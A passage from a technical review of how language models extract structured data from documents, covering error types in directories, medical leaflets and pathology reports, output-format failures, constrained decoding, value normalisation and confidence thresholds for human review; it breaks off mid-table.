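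Two of the same researchers later worked on a larger test, *Chronos* (Hufe, Griesshaber and colleagues, 2026), which used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 8,765 entries from French trade directories. Allowing for small differences, Gemini matched 95% of locations and house numbers, 91% of names and 90% of occupations. It matched only 6% of titles and 5% of the values in a field called "facility", which the directories often print as special symbols. Newspapers were much harder, and the system missed 201 of 506 articles and headlines, mainly because articles run across columns and continue elsewhere. Models still have trouble with pages where related text is scattered, though regular lists no longer seem to be much of an obstacle.

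Dahl and colleagues faced the heading problem on a larger scale, because their American directory lists each town once and then its doctors, sometimes over several columns or pages. Their workflow with Gemini 2.0 Flash finds the town headings and doctors' names in the OCR text, assigns each town to the doctors listed before the next heading, and then reads the other details from the page image. For the 1921 edition, it matched a manual transcription on 86 to 89% of towns. A conventional program with hand-tuned rules, written by coding agents, reached 95 to 97% from the same OCR text.

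Entries that the researchers couldn't match to the transcription account for about 6 points of Gemini's shortfall. The other 5 to 8 points come from doctors who are listed in both sources but with different towns. A program that applies the same rule every time may be the better tool for a directory that follows one convention for more than a thousand pages, but it would be of little use on referrals from fifty practices, each with its own form.

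### Entries that shouldn't be there

A list can grow in several ways. A model may return a heading or a subtotal as an entry, repeat the last row of one page at the top of the next, or split one entry in two. In the doctors' directory, some doctors have a full entry under one town and a short cross-reference under another, such as "See Chicago". A system that treats both as people will count the doctor twice. (A minimum list length in the schema can also cause surplus records, as the email and medication lists showed.)

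Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as an entry. The 1797 Dresden directory lists one address with only a note that the house there had burned down. Greif and colleagues point out that some researchers would leave this out and others would keep the address.

The number of extracted entries with no match in the answer key is an upper estimate of the surplus until somebody checks them against the pages, because the key may be missing real entries. Hufe and colleagues hand-checked the 144 directory entries that their system returned with no match in the key. None was invented, and most were real entries that the human annotators had missed. Dahl and colleagues found 2,327 entries in their best 1921 output with no counterpart in the manual transcription, about 1.9% of the total, and have not yet compared them with the page images.

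### Medication leaflets

Kirchsteiger, Heiler and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline*, used GPT-4o to extract 36 fields from each of ten Austrian medication leaflets. They sorted the errors into four types:

- Assignment errors, in which the model found the information but grouped it wrongly. In one leaflet, precautions for elderly patients and for patients with kidney disease belonged to a single block on special populations, and the model returned them as separate items.
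- Missing information, often warnings in nested bullet points.
- Interpretation errors, where the leaflet itself was ambiguous. Some leaflets cover several strengths of a drug without clearly linking each dose to a strength.
- False information, such as doses for age groups that the leaflet doesn't mention. This appeared in early testing, and the researchers reduced it by telling the model to answer "None" when the leaflet had no answer.

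The first type resembles misplacement, but the values are in the right field and only the boundaries between them are wrong. It could equally count as a surplus record, since one item became two.

For 20 of the 36 fields, including the manufacturer's details, GPT-4o was right in all ten leaflets. Each field scored 1 or 0 per leaflet, and a list had to be complete and correct to score 1. The lowest average scores were 0.20 for precautions, 0.30 for interactions with other medicines and 0.40 for side effects. A score of 0.20 means that eight of the ten leaflets had at least one error in the precautions, not that 80% of the precautions were wrong. The researchers judged the answers themselves, without a pharmacist, and ten leaflets are too few for precise rates.

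All ten outputs passed an automatic check against a standard format for health data, which tests only their structure.

### Breast cancer reports

Hart and Bergamaschi (2026), in *Agent-based large language model system for extracting structured data*, tested seven models on breast cancer pathology reports, with a schema of 229 fields. They began with 864 synthetic cases, of which 445 contained a correct value for the field and 419 did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, at 99.0%.

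They also report that this model returned a value it shouldn't have in 21 of the 864 cases. That conflicts with its reported accuracy of 99.0%, which allows about nine errors in total, and with its reported 99.5% success rate on the 419 cases without an answer, which implies only two false positives. Depending on which figure is wrong, the model may have returned a value in anywhere from 0.5% to 5% of those 419 cases.

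The published examples raise doubts about whether these cases are model errors. In one apparent case of a number put in the wrong field, the text under "Tumor Site" includes the words "Found number 8". The expected value was a distance of 8 cm from the nipple, but the model returned "8 o'clock", a standard way to describe a position on the breast. Nothing in the quoted text indicates a distance, so a pathologist might have made the same choice. In an example of a false positive, the answer key gives a score of 3, but the text says only that the tumour is malignant.

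The more useful results come from 90 real reports, in which specialists had annotated 6,651 fields with values. The models returned between 61.8% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 87.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of these values correctly. On the synthetic cases that had an answer, the same two models had found 90.2% and 97.8%. The annotators didn't mark blank fields, so the results don't show how often the models returned too much. The share of misplaced values is also unknown, because a misplaced value and a value left blank both count as misses.

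### UniKIE-Bench

*UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a wider test, covering 15 vision-language models and 6,133 documents. For 4,472 of the documents, all those in a category, such as retail receipts or nutrition labels, share one schema. The other 1,661 are synthetic receipts, forms, invoices and contracts in English and Chinese, each with its own schema. The table gives F1 scores for four models, with averages over the four document types in each language.

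| Model | Shared schemas | Own schema, English | Own schema, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.4% | 85.2% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.1% | 69.1% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5 | 67.2% | 63.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7% | 49.7% | 29.7% |

Ji and colleagues conclude that varied schemas and complex layouts cause large losses. The evidence on layouts is fairly good. On English documents with their own schemas, GPT-5 scored 80.6% on receipts and 50.1% on forms, while Gemini scored 93.6% and 80.4%. The evidence on schemas is weaker because the two groups also differ in their documents. GPT-5's average drops by 20 points between them, but by only 4 points on the English documents alone. The researchers also shrank every image to at most 1.6 million pixels and counted any wrong character as an error, so some of the losses are misreadings.

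Ji and colleagues sort typical errors into four groups that match the distinctions in this section quite well, giving examples of each but no counts. A model may misread a character, returning a tax of 4.32 instead of 2.32. It may take text from the wrong place, such as the line next to an address. It may find the right area but confuse two fields, giving the net total as the gross amount. It may also return an address that isn't on the page. The second and third errors both put the wrong text in a field, but the second comes from misreading the layout and the third from confusing what the fields mean.

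They also checked whether each returned value appears in the document's OCR text. Models with similar shares of values found in the text could have very different F1 scores. Such a check catches many made-up values, but not values copied from the document into the wrong field.

People who checked the output used for *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset of facts from hospital discharge notes, found 231 omissions and 157 items with a wrong attribute, such as the dosage or category. These were the two main types of error, and both were concentrated in the sections on physical examination and past medical history.

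### Field descriptions that name the likely confusion

The easiest way to fix a misunderstood field is to describe it better. Given only "Patient's phone", a model may extract the practice's number from the letterhead. A better description specifies which number to exclude and when to return null: "The patient's own number, not the practice's number in the letterhead; null if only the practice's number appears."

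The format of the descriptions can also affect accuracy. *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* (2025) used a schema of 51 features. When the descriptions were in a comma-separated table, models often applied one feature's description to another. Rewriting them as JSON Schema, which keeps each description next to its field, greatly reduced this error. Developers can also use past errors to find descriptions that need work. *PARSE* (2025) automates this by giving a language model the failed extractions and asking it to revise the schema.

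A model can make an error that its prompt explicitly warns against. Greif and colleagues wrote in capitals in their prompt that "Wittwe" (widow) is not an occupation, but Gemini 2.0 Flash entered it as one for at least two women in the Trier directory. Those entries contained nothing else that could fill the field, so the only alternative was to leave it blank.

Current systems have trouble when a document defines a term differently from its ordinary meaning. *ExtractBench Pro* (November 2026), a benchmark of unusual documents, includes an import-duty file that defines its own terms. In one output, the coding agent Codex gave values that fit the ordinary meaning instead. On a racing document, one of OpenAI's Sol models was off by exactly one on 29 of 58 lines. That would happen if it used decimal odds, which include the returned stake, instead of odds to one (3 to 1 is 4.0 in decimal form).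 Copying the document's definition into the field description might help, but only if the developer knows in advance that the document has one.

### Finding the section first

Another approach is to find the relevant section and extract only from that. If the model receives only the "Family history" section, it can't confuse the mother's illness with one in the patient's own history, provided the software keeps track of which section it sent.

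The leaflet study used this method for its hardest fields. One call copied out the chapter on what to consider before taking the medicine, and further calls extracted the contraindications, warnings, precautions and interactions from that chapter. In one example, this cut the number of tokens from 15,873 to 5,643. The effect on accuracy is unclear because Kirchsteiger and colleagues didn't score the same fields without the first step. Precautions and interactions were still among the worst fields, while contraindications, which went through the same two steps, had no errors. So the model apparently found the right chapter but made its mistakes within it, where groups of patients and lists of medicines are nested inside each other.

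The method can also fail when its first step misses a passage, as happened in CroissantMiner. Hart and Bergamaschi's system first isolates each section by searching for fixed text patterns. Real reports with unusual headings might not match those patterns, which could explain some of the drop in performance from synthetic to real reports.

Language models can find sections without fixed patterns, though not perfectly. Zhou and Miller (2024), in *Generalizable clinical note section identification with large language models*, asked GPT-4 to divide 50 hospital discharge notes into 27 types of section. The overall F1 was 0.77, and only nine types scored above 0.9. Newer models are presumably better, but a developer should still measure section-finding separately.

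### Keeping the layout in the text

A less drastic option than selecting a single section is to send the whole document with its structure intact. Keeping the structure can matter more than the size of the model, as it did with the academic transcripts. Software can preserve headings by starting each passage with all the headings it falls under, so that a line reads "Family history > Mother > breast cancer at 52". *Document Retrieval-Aware Chunking (D-RAC)* (2026), which prepares documents for search, does this for each section, adding a few dozen tokens.

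But the software has to pick the right headings. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025), a study of German patent registers, prompts the model to take the class number from the headings within the columns and ignore the line at the top of the page. That line also contains a class number, so the model could easily mistake it for a heading.

Having the model return the heading with each record also helps, because a reviewer can then see that 40 residents share a street heading and check it once. If the heading is wrong, one correction fixes all 40 addresses.

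### Allowing inference only in marked fields

A model can have the right section and the right field and still conclude too much. The usual instruction is to extract only what the text states, but some projects need more. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) includes a prompt to extract what a hospital note "explicitly or strongly implies". This is sensible for research on large groups of patients, but the model has to decide how strong an implication must be, and the output doesn't show which values were stated and which were inferred.

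A schema can separate stated diagnoses from inferred ones. A "diagnosis_stated" field would accept only a diagnosis that appears in the document, and an optional "diagnosis_inferred" field would accept a conclusion along with the words that led to it. For the patient on metformin, "diagnosis_stated" would be null and "diagnosis_inferred" would be "type 2 diabetes", with the prescription as evidence. A doctor could use the inference or ignore it, and a count of confirmed diagnoses would leave it out.

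This gives the model somewhere to put a conclusion that it might otherwise enter as fact, much as an escape value lets it decline to answer. But the bed-rest and cancer errors show that models don't always follow a rule about evidence, so some inferences would probably still go in the stated field. The extra fields also encourage the model to infer more. They seem worth adding where somebody will use the conclusion, as with a clot-risk score. For the clinic's referral form, it is simpler to ask for the reason as written and leave out the bronchitis, since the next doctor will make the diagnosis anyway.

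## Inconsistent output formats

Format errors occur at three levels. An output may fail to parse, parse but break the schema, or be valid but format the same kind of value differently from one record to the next. The table gives an example of each level, using a referral date of 3 June 2026 and a dose of 300 mg. In the schema, "referral_date" is text and "dose_mg" is a number.

| Level | Date | Dose | What the software does |
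|---|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | "referral_date": 03/06/2026 | "dose_mg": 300mg | rejects the whole output |
| Parses but breaks the schema | "date": "2026-06-03" | "dose_mg": "300 mg" | rejects the record and can name the field |
| Valid but inconsistent | "2026-06-03" in one record, "3 June 2026" in the next | 300 in one record, 0.3 in the next | accepts both |

The only fault in the top row is a missing pair of quotation marks, but the clinic loses the whole record because of it. The bottom row causes no error message, but a search for doses above 100 mg will miss the patient whose dose the model gave in grams.

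### What clean-up can recover

Software can repair many broken outputs without calling the model again. To measure how much this helps, Kotte (2026), in *PromptPort*, gave six open models 37,346 short descriptions of photographs and asked for six fields as JSON, including the camera, lens and aperture. Strict scoring gave no credit to an output that failed to parse, had missing or extra keys, or had a value of the wrong type. Kotte then rescored the outputs after automatic clean-up. The figures are F1 scores.

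| Model | Strict | After clean-up | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 0.685 | 0.745 | 0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.522 | 0.656 | 0.134 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.421 | 0.588 | 0.167 |
| Phi-3 | 0.284 | 0.398 | 0.114 |
| StableLM | 0.168 | 0.312 | 0.144 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.116 | 0.246 | 0.130 |

The clean-up has five steps:

1. Remove code fences, the marks that chat programs use to display a block of code.
2. Find the JSON object inside any surrounding prose.
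3. Repair common slips, such as single quotation marks or a comma too many.
4. Match key names regardless of capitals, and standardise values such as "f/2.8" and "f2.8".
5. Add any missing key with a null.

Most of the failures were easy to repair. Code fences accounted for 35 to 45% of them, prose around the JSON for 20 to 30%, and comments after it for 10 to 20%.

Clean-up can't correct a wrong value or recover one that the model never wrote. Step 5 can hide a missing value, because the null it adds makes the record valid even when the description names a lens. Clean-up more than doubled Gemma-2B's score, but only to 0.246, so most of its errors weren't caused by brackets or fences.

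The scores only weakly support Kotte's argument that extraction fails in production because of unreliable formatting and not because models lack understanding. Clean-up narrows the gap between the best and worst models only from 0.569 to 0.499, so most of the difference between them is in the values.

Larger models also break the format when the output is long. In Contextual AI's ExtractBench (Ferguson et al.), 103 of the 210 attempts by six commercial models from 2025 produced no valid output. Of these, 41 returned an empty response, 31 had a comma before a closing bracket, which JSON forbids, and 9 stopped partway through. Another 20 exceeded Anthropic's limit of 100 pages per file, and 2 failed because the document was too long for the model's context. Only Claude and Gemini models made the comma error, and 20 of the 31 cases came from financial filings with a 369-field schema. A short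 script could fix this error, but a strict parser discarded the outputs, some of them very large.

### JSON, XML and YAML

*Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) compares JSON with two other notations for structured data. XML puts each value between named tags, and YAML uses colons and indentation. Seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters processed just over 100 hospital notes. The models were prompted for either all the data in a note or a single category (medications, symptoms or demographics). For two of the models, the table shows the share of outputs that parsed.

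| Model and request | JSON | XML | YAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, all data | 100.0% | 61.7% | 44.9% |
| Phi-4, one category | 100.0% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all data | 59.8% | 54.2% | 23.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one category | 97.8% | 96.9% | 92.2% |

JSON parsed most often for every model with both kinds of request. Narrowing the request often helped more than changing the notation, which is another reason to give a model a fixed list of fields. The study measured only whether the outputs parsed, not whether their values were right.

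Medical notes contain many characters with special meanings in data formats. A blood pressure of 128/68 breaks JSON if the model leaves out the quotation marks, an ampersand can break XML, and a second colon on a line can break YAML. The comparison is somewhat biased against YAML because the dataset replaces names with placeholders that contain asterisks, which YAML parsers interpret as references to other parts of the file. Ordinary notes don't have these placeholders.

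In 218 cases, about 2.4% of all outputs, a model repeated the same text until it reached the length limit. One output repeated "Hepatic dysfunction" over and over. These loops occurred 31 times in JSON, 78 times in XML and 109 times in YAML. The models always chose the most probable next token, which makes such loops more likely. Constrained decoding wouldn't necessarily stop them, because a list with the same entry 500 times is valid JSON unless the schema sets a maximum length.

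### Small models that return the schema

Some small models return parts of the schema instead of filling it in. *VAREX* tested 20 models on 1,777 US government forms, nearly all with different schemas. Qwen3-VL 2B got 34.2% of the fields right from page images, but 91.5% on the documents where its output had the right structure. It had often found the correct values but wrapped them in pieces of the schema. InternVL3.5 1B more often copied out the schema's definitions and gave no values. The prompt had told both models to return the extracted values and not the schema.

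Reusable definitions in JSON Schema triggered the problem. They let a developer define something once, such as an address, and refer to it from several fields. Badly structured outputs rose from 2–3% on flat schemas to 68–69% on schemas with these definitions. Replacing each reference with the full definition raised Qwen's accuracy on these documents from 27.4% to 91.8% and InternVL's from 22.3% to 73.9%. Pydantic, a widely used tool for writing schemas, produces reusable definitions by default, so a developer may have them without knowing it.

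The benchmark's software required valid JSON but did not enforce each document's schema. Enforcing the schemas would presumably have stopped the models from returning definitions, though *VAREX* doesn't test this.

The h2oVL models received a template with empty values instead of a schema. They never copied the template back, but the 800-million-parameter version left 52% of the fields empty and the 2-billion version left 27% empty. The smaller version was also 2.1 times as accurate on the first quarter of the fields as on the last. Placing the most important fields first might help such a model, although using a better model is safer. Besides using a larger model, training one specifically for extraction can help. NuExtract 2.0, a 2-billion-parameter model trained this way, scored 90.8%, compared with 9.7% for the model it was built from.

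### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding blocks any token that would break the schema, so there is less to repair afterwards. For example, if the schema requires "dose_mg" to be a number or null and the page says "300 mg", the model can output 300 or null but not the string "300 mg".

1. Before the model starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what can come next at each point in the output.
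2. After writing the key, the model gives a probability of 0.60 to a quotation mark (the start of "300 mg"), 0.30 to 300, 0.05 to null and 0.05 to various other tokens, none of which the schema allows here.
3. The software rules out the quotation mark and the other forbidden tokens and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.35. The number 300 now has a probability of 0.86 and null has 0.14, and the software picks one.
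4. The grammar moves on. After 300, it allows another digit, a decimal point, a comma or a closing bracket, but not "mg".
5. The model can end the output only when every required field is present and every bracket is closed.

A completed output is therefore certain to parse and to follow every schema rule that the software enforces.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that the method cannot make the right answer less likely under certain conditions. Let $P(Y)$ be the model's own probability of writing the answer $Y$, and let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ of that answer. If the constraint allows $Y$, its new probability is

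$$P_C(Y)=\frac{P(Y)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

Because no $Z_t$ can exceed 1, $P_C(Y)$ is at least $P(Y)$. This holds only if the prompt, the required format and any reasoning before the answer are the same in both cases. The constraint also has to allow the right answer. If a field is required and can't be null, the constraint excludes the right answer when the document leaves that field blank.

The proof doesn't cover wrong answers, which can become much more likely. Suppose an urgency field allows only "urgent" and "not urgent". Without the constraint, the model would write "urgent" with probability 0.40, "not stated" with 0.57 and "not urgent" with 0.03. The word "not" therefore has a probability of 0.60 at the first step, and the grammar allows it because "not urgent" is a permitted value. The grammar then blocks "stated", so the model has to continue with "urgent", which raises the probability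 of "not urgent" from 0.03 to 0.60. The most likely unconstrained output was "not stated", which a parser would reject and somebody could then check.

Some researchers have tried to avoid this by weighting complete outputs instead of single tokens. In the example, "urgent" would then have a probability of 0.93. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick note in *The Format Tax* (2026) that the exact calculation is impractical, so such methods rely on approximations.

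Results on the emails in LLMStructBench show a similar shift from visible to hidden errors. Tenckhoff and colleagues compared giving the schema only in the prompt with also enforcing it during decoding. The table gives the totals across all their models.

| | Schema in the prompt | Schema in the prompt and enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Failed outputs | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing keys or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
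| Deviating values or extra keys | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Fully correct outputs | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Enforcing the schema almost eliminated failed outputs, but the number of fully correct ones fell slightly. Some of the additional wrong values must come from outputs that previously failed and so had no values to mark. This doesn't fully explain the increase, because the number of GPT-4o outputs with at least one error also rose, from 473 to 555 out of 995. When the software enforced the schema but the prompt didn't include it, only 6,129 outputs were fully correct, so it is worth doing both.

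### Schemas that providers reject

Commercial structured output modes work only if the provider accepts the schema. Ferguson and colleagues repeated their 210 attempts with the modes from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%. Most of the fall came from the CV schema, which all three providers rejected. It had produced 26 valid outputs when it was only text in the prompt. Valid outputs for all other documents fell only from 81 to 77. On research papers, enforcing the schema helped OpenAI's models a great deal, raising GPT-5.2's share of correct fields from 6.2% to 51.0%.

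Ferguson and colleagues also suggest that keeping to a grammar may take capacity away from reading the document, because GPT-5's score on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. However, this score counts every field of an invalid output as wrong, so two invalid outputs among the ten agreements could explain the drop. Providers change their schema limits over time, and a developer can check whether a provider accepts a schema by sending a single request.

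### Valid outputs with the wrong values

The Structured Output Benchmark compares 21 models' schema compliance with the accuracy of their values. Singh and colleagues gave the models encyclopedia passages, OCR text from documents and meeting transcripts. For each kind of text, the last two columns give the most accurate model's scores, first when a value has to match the answer key exactly and then with partial credit for shared words.

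| | Average length in tokens | Schemas rated hard | Outputs that fit the schema, by model | Exact match | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 919 | 61% | 86 to 99.97% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| OCR text | 527 | 88% | 75 to 99.5% | 67.2% | 83.7% |
| Meeting transcripts | 7,373 | 98% | 54 to 99% | 23.7% | 46.4% |

On the passages, most models come close to perfect schema compliance, while even the best gets 17% of the values wrong under exact matching.

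Noise is not a good explanation for the fall from 83.0% to 23.7%, because the inputs contained few recognition errors. People had written the meeting transcripts, and the researchers had checked the OCR text. The transcripts are much longer than the passages, their schemas are harder, and the questions are more open. One question asks for the key technical decisions about data handling, which two careful readers would probably word differently.

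Exact matching penalises formatting differences heavily. A model that wrote "First of December" got no credit because the key had "December 1st". Another returned an ISBN without the prefix "ISBN:" and also scored zero, although most databases would want the number alone. A list with the right items in a different order loses credit too. But even with partial credit, the best score on the transcripts is below 50%, so formatting can't explain all of the errors.

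An output that breaks the schema scores zero on every value, which affects the rankings. Gemma 4 31B leads on OCR text with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 55.9%. But 99.5% of Gemma's outputs fit the schema, compared with 78.6% of Gemini's. Dividing each model's accuracy by this share gives its accuracy on valid outputs, which is about 68% for Gemma and 71% for Gemini. Gemma's lead therefore seems to come from following the format rather than reading the text better, unless Gemini's valid outputs were for easier documents.

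### Whether strict formats reduce accuracy

Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether requiring a format makes a model's answers worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, often did worse on reasoning problems when they had to answer in JSON, but sometimes did better on classification. One cause was field order. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning came too late to help. In an extraction schema, a field that the model has to work out should likewise come after the fields it depends on.

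Later studies separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic and writing. Qwen3-32B lost an average of 5.8 points across the three reasoning tasks and four formats when the prompt asked for a format, and 8.0 when the decoder also enforced it. Across the six open models, 39 comparisons showed a significant effect, and the request alone produced it in 36 of them. Three recent commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost nothing on average when asked for a format.

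*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern on 200 school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON barely lowered accuracy, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Nguyen and colleagues compared free and constrained decoding with the same prompt and format, and found that constrained decoding was at least as accurate in open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

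These results conflict less than they seem to. All three studies tested Qwen3-8B, and enforcement changed its accuracy by a few points in each: down 2.1 on average in the first, down 1.2 in the second, and up 3.0 on the last-letter task in the third, where the constraint also required an answer of exactly four letters. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues assumes that the model's reasoning stays the same, but a grammar that applies from the first token can prevent a model from reasoning before it answers, which might be what happened to Llama. The size of the loss depends on the model, so a developer who uses a small model should measure the loss.

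Researchers agree more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and format the answer afterwards. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), this recovered 80% of the lost accuracy for a Claude Haiku model and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. Forcing GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call, with no room to reason, cut its accuracy on hard mathematics problems to 10%.

Most of this evidence comes from puzzles and mathematics, whereas extraction consists largely of finding and copying. Singh and colleagues tested schema enforcement directly on their meeting transcripts with three models. Exact accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 points, and the gains were about as large as expected from the increase in valid outputs. GPT-5.4's share of valid outputs instead fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, possibly because some outputs reached the length limit. There is little reason to avoid enforcing the schema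 for fields that a model only has to copy, but the model should be able to reason before it fills in a field that requires a calculation.

### The same value in different forms

A schema can require a number or a date, but it usually doesn't restrict the wording in text fields, and models fill these inconsistently. In *Large Language Models can extract morphological data from taxonomic descriptions*, Schmidt-Lebuhn and Knerr (2025) used GPT-4o to extract 51 traits from 1,121 descriptions of Australian daisies. The prompt named the unit for every measurement, but only some answers included it. Capitalization varied, and GPT-4o once wrote "No data" instead of "null". A smaller model, OpenChat, also used "Not specified", "N/A", "Not mentioned" and a dash for missing values.

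Even the same model can give different outputs for the same input. When GPT-4o processed 109 descriptions twice with the same prompts, 67.0% of the cells with data in at least one run matched exactly. Another 12.0% differed only in form, such as "corymbose" and "corymbose clusters". In 16.7%, one run had a value and the other had none, which no formatting rule can fix.

Inconsistent formatting is a smaller problem on printed forms. *VAREX* scored the same outputs by exact match and with partial credit for near matches, and the scores differed by an average of only 2.4 points. The gap was 9.7 points for Gemma 3 4B, which the researchers attribute to formatting, so how much cleanup the output needs depends partly on the model.

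### Normalisation and its risks

Normalisation means converting different forms of a value into one. Schmidt-Lebuhn and Knerr grouped similar answers with a data-cleaning program, changed everything to lower case and removed units from the numbers. The table gives invented examples of common rules and how each can go wrong.

| Kind of value | Rule | Works for | Goes wrong for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Remove the unit | "30 mm" in a field for millimetres | "3 cm", which becomes 3 |
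| Number | Remove commas | "1,250" on a British invoice | "1,25" on a German one, which becomes 125 |
| Name | Keep the initial and surname | "Dr Peter Osei" and "P. Osei" | Peter and Paula Osei, who become one doctor |
| Category | Map similar labels to one | "GP" and "family doctor" | "suspected" and "confirmed", if both become "yes" |

All of these rules remove information, sometimes the information that would have revealed an error. For example, "3 cm" is easy to notice in a column of millimetre values, but harder to notice once the unit is removed. The software should convert each value to the column's unit before removing the unit. This doesn't help when the model itself leaves out the unit. OpenChat gave a number in the wrong unit in 124 cells, and in a trial, DeepSeek-R1 returned "500" for a length of 0.5 mm.

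As with misspellings, it is usually safer for the model to copy the value as printed. Ordinary software can then convert it, and if the conversion rule is wrong, someone can fix the rule and rerun it without calling the model again. If the schema requires a standard date, the model has to convert the value itself, and it may do so differently from record to record.

The date 03/04/2025 is 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. Suppose the clinic's software reads every date with the day first, and a few referrals come from American doctors. Of the 365 dates in a year, 221 have a day above 12. When these are written the American way, the software reads the day as an impossible month and reports an error. Another 12, such as 04/04/2025, are the same in both orders. The software reads the remaining 132, or 36%, as valid but wrong dates. Some date-reading programs swap the day and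 month whenever the month is impossible. This corrects the 221 dates but also removes the errors, which were the only warning that the other 132 could be wrong.

Other evidence in the document often shows whether the day or month comes first. A second date such as 25/03/2025 shows that the day comes first, if the same person wrote both. Three random dates would all have a day of 12 or lower only about 6% of the time. The sender's address helps too, and a referral date can't be later than the day the form arrived. If the date is still ambiguous, the clinic can store "03/04/2025" as printed and leave the standard date null until somebody asks the practice.

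## Deciding which values to accept

A system can put each value a model returns straight into the database or send it to a person first. To choose, it can look for evidence in the document, compare the value with another system's, use a confidence score, or test the value against rules. Each check misses certain errors and rejects some correct values.

### Coverage and error

If a check gives each value a score $c$, a developer can set a threshold $t$. The system accepts values that score at least $t$ and sends the rest to review. Coverage is the share of values that it accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted values that are wrong:

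$$\text{coverage}(t)=P(c\ge t),\qquad \text{risk}(t)=P(\text{wrong}\mid c\ge t)$$

Suppose the clinic's pipeline returns 1,000 values, of which 100 are wrong. The table gives invented results for two thresholds.

| Threshold | Accepted (coverage) | Wrong among accepted (risk) | Sent to review | Wrong among reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 800 (80%) | 24 (3%) | 200 | 76 |
| 0.95 | 500 (50%) | 5 (1%) | 500 | 95 |

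At the higher threshold, staff check 300 more values and see 19 more errors, or about one for every 16 values, compared with one for every 2.6 among the 200 values with the lowest scores. The extra checking is therefore worthwhile only if catching an error is worth more than about 16 checks. That is probably true for an allergy but not for a fax number, so it makes sense to set the threshold separately for each kind of field.

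*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that accuracy among accepted values means little unless the evaluator also reports coverage. A system can reach 100% accuracy by accepting only its ten easiest values.

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) reports 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage on invoices where 73.3% of all extracted values were right. By the same arithmetic, this is impossible, because even a score that ranked every right value above every wrong one could reach only 73.3/80, or about 92%.

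### Why thresholds miss their target

A developer usually sets the threshold on documents with known answers. For a target risk of $\alpha$, a common rule picks the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{1+\text{wrong values accepted}}{1+\text{values accepted}}\le\alpha$$

The added 1 is a small safety margin. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, tested this rule on values that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from the OCR text of receipts. The full set has 13,859 values from 800 receipts, and automatic scoring marked 49.0% of them as right. Gurram, who works for the company Zasti AI, split the receipts in half 40 times, set the threshold on one half and measured the risk on the other. With a target of 10%, three things went wrong:

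- Errors cluster. One bad scan can spoil every value on a receipt, so the values gave only about half as much evidence as their number suggests.
- Reusing data makes a score look too good. When Gurram trained a score and set its threshold on the same values, the system accepted 41.6% of values with a risk of 12.7%, and it missed the target in 95% of the splits. With separate receipts for the two steps, it accepted 26.6% with a risk of 9.2%.
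- Tied scores leave few places to put a threshold. In the first version of the data, a software fault had set one of the signals to zero for every value, and many values ended up with the same score. A threshold has to accept or reject such a group whole.

After these corrections, the system accepted 31.8% of values with an average risk of 9.6%. But the risk exceeded 10% in nearly half of the splits, because the rule controls only the average. A stricter procedure, designed to keep the risk within the target at least 90% of the time, accepted 14.0% of values. Treating whole receipts as the independent units, which is more realistic, reduced this to 6.0%. "At most 10% errors" can mean on average or nearly always, so buyers may want to ask which is meant.

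The true risk may have been much lower. Three people rechecked 149 accepted values and found only two wrong (1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 4.8%). Gurram attributes the difference to overly strict automatic scoring, since 21% of the values it marked as wrong were right. Correcting for that would lower a risk of 9.7% only to about 7.7%, so the scoring must have made this mistake more often on the accepted values, or something else contributed. Errors in the answer key can make a system send far more values to review than it needs to.

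### Asking for a quotation

The most direct evidence for a value is the passage it came from. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) describes a July 2026 system that collects facts about battery experiments, such as cell chemistry and capacity, from dataset web pages and research papers. For every value, the model has to copy a passage word for word from the source. The passage must occur in the source and support the value. If no passage does, the model has to return "not stated", even if it could guess the chemistry from the dataset's name.

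Software then searches the source for the passage and rejects the value if the passage isn't there. This tests only whether the passage occurs in the source, so the model and the human reviewers still have to determine whether it supports the value. The table applies the search to four fields from the clinic's referral form, with invented quotations.

| Field | Value returned | Passage quoted | On the form? | Outcome |
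|---|---|---|---|---|
| allergies | None known | "no known allergies" | no | rejects a fabrication |
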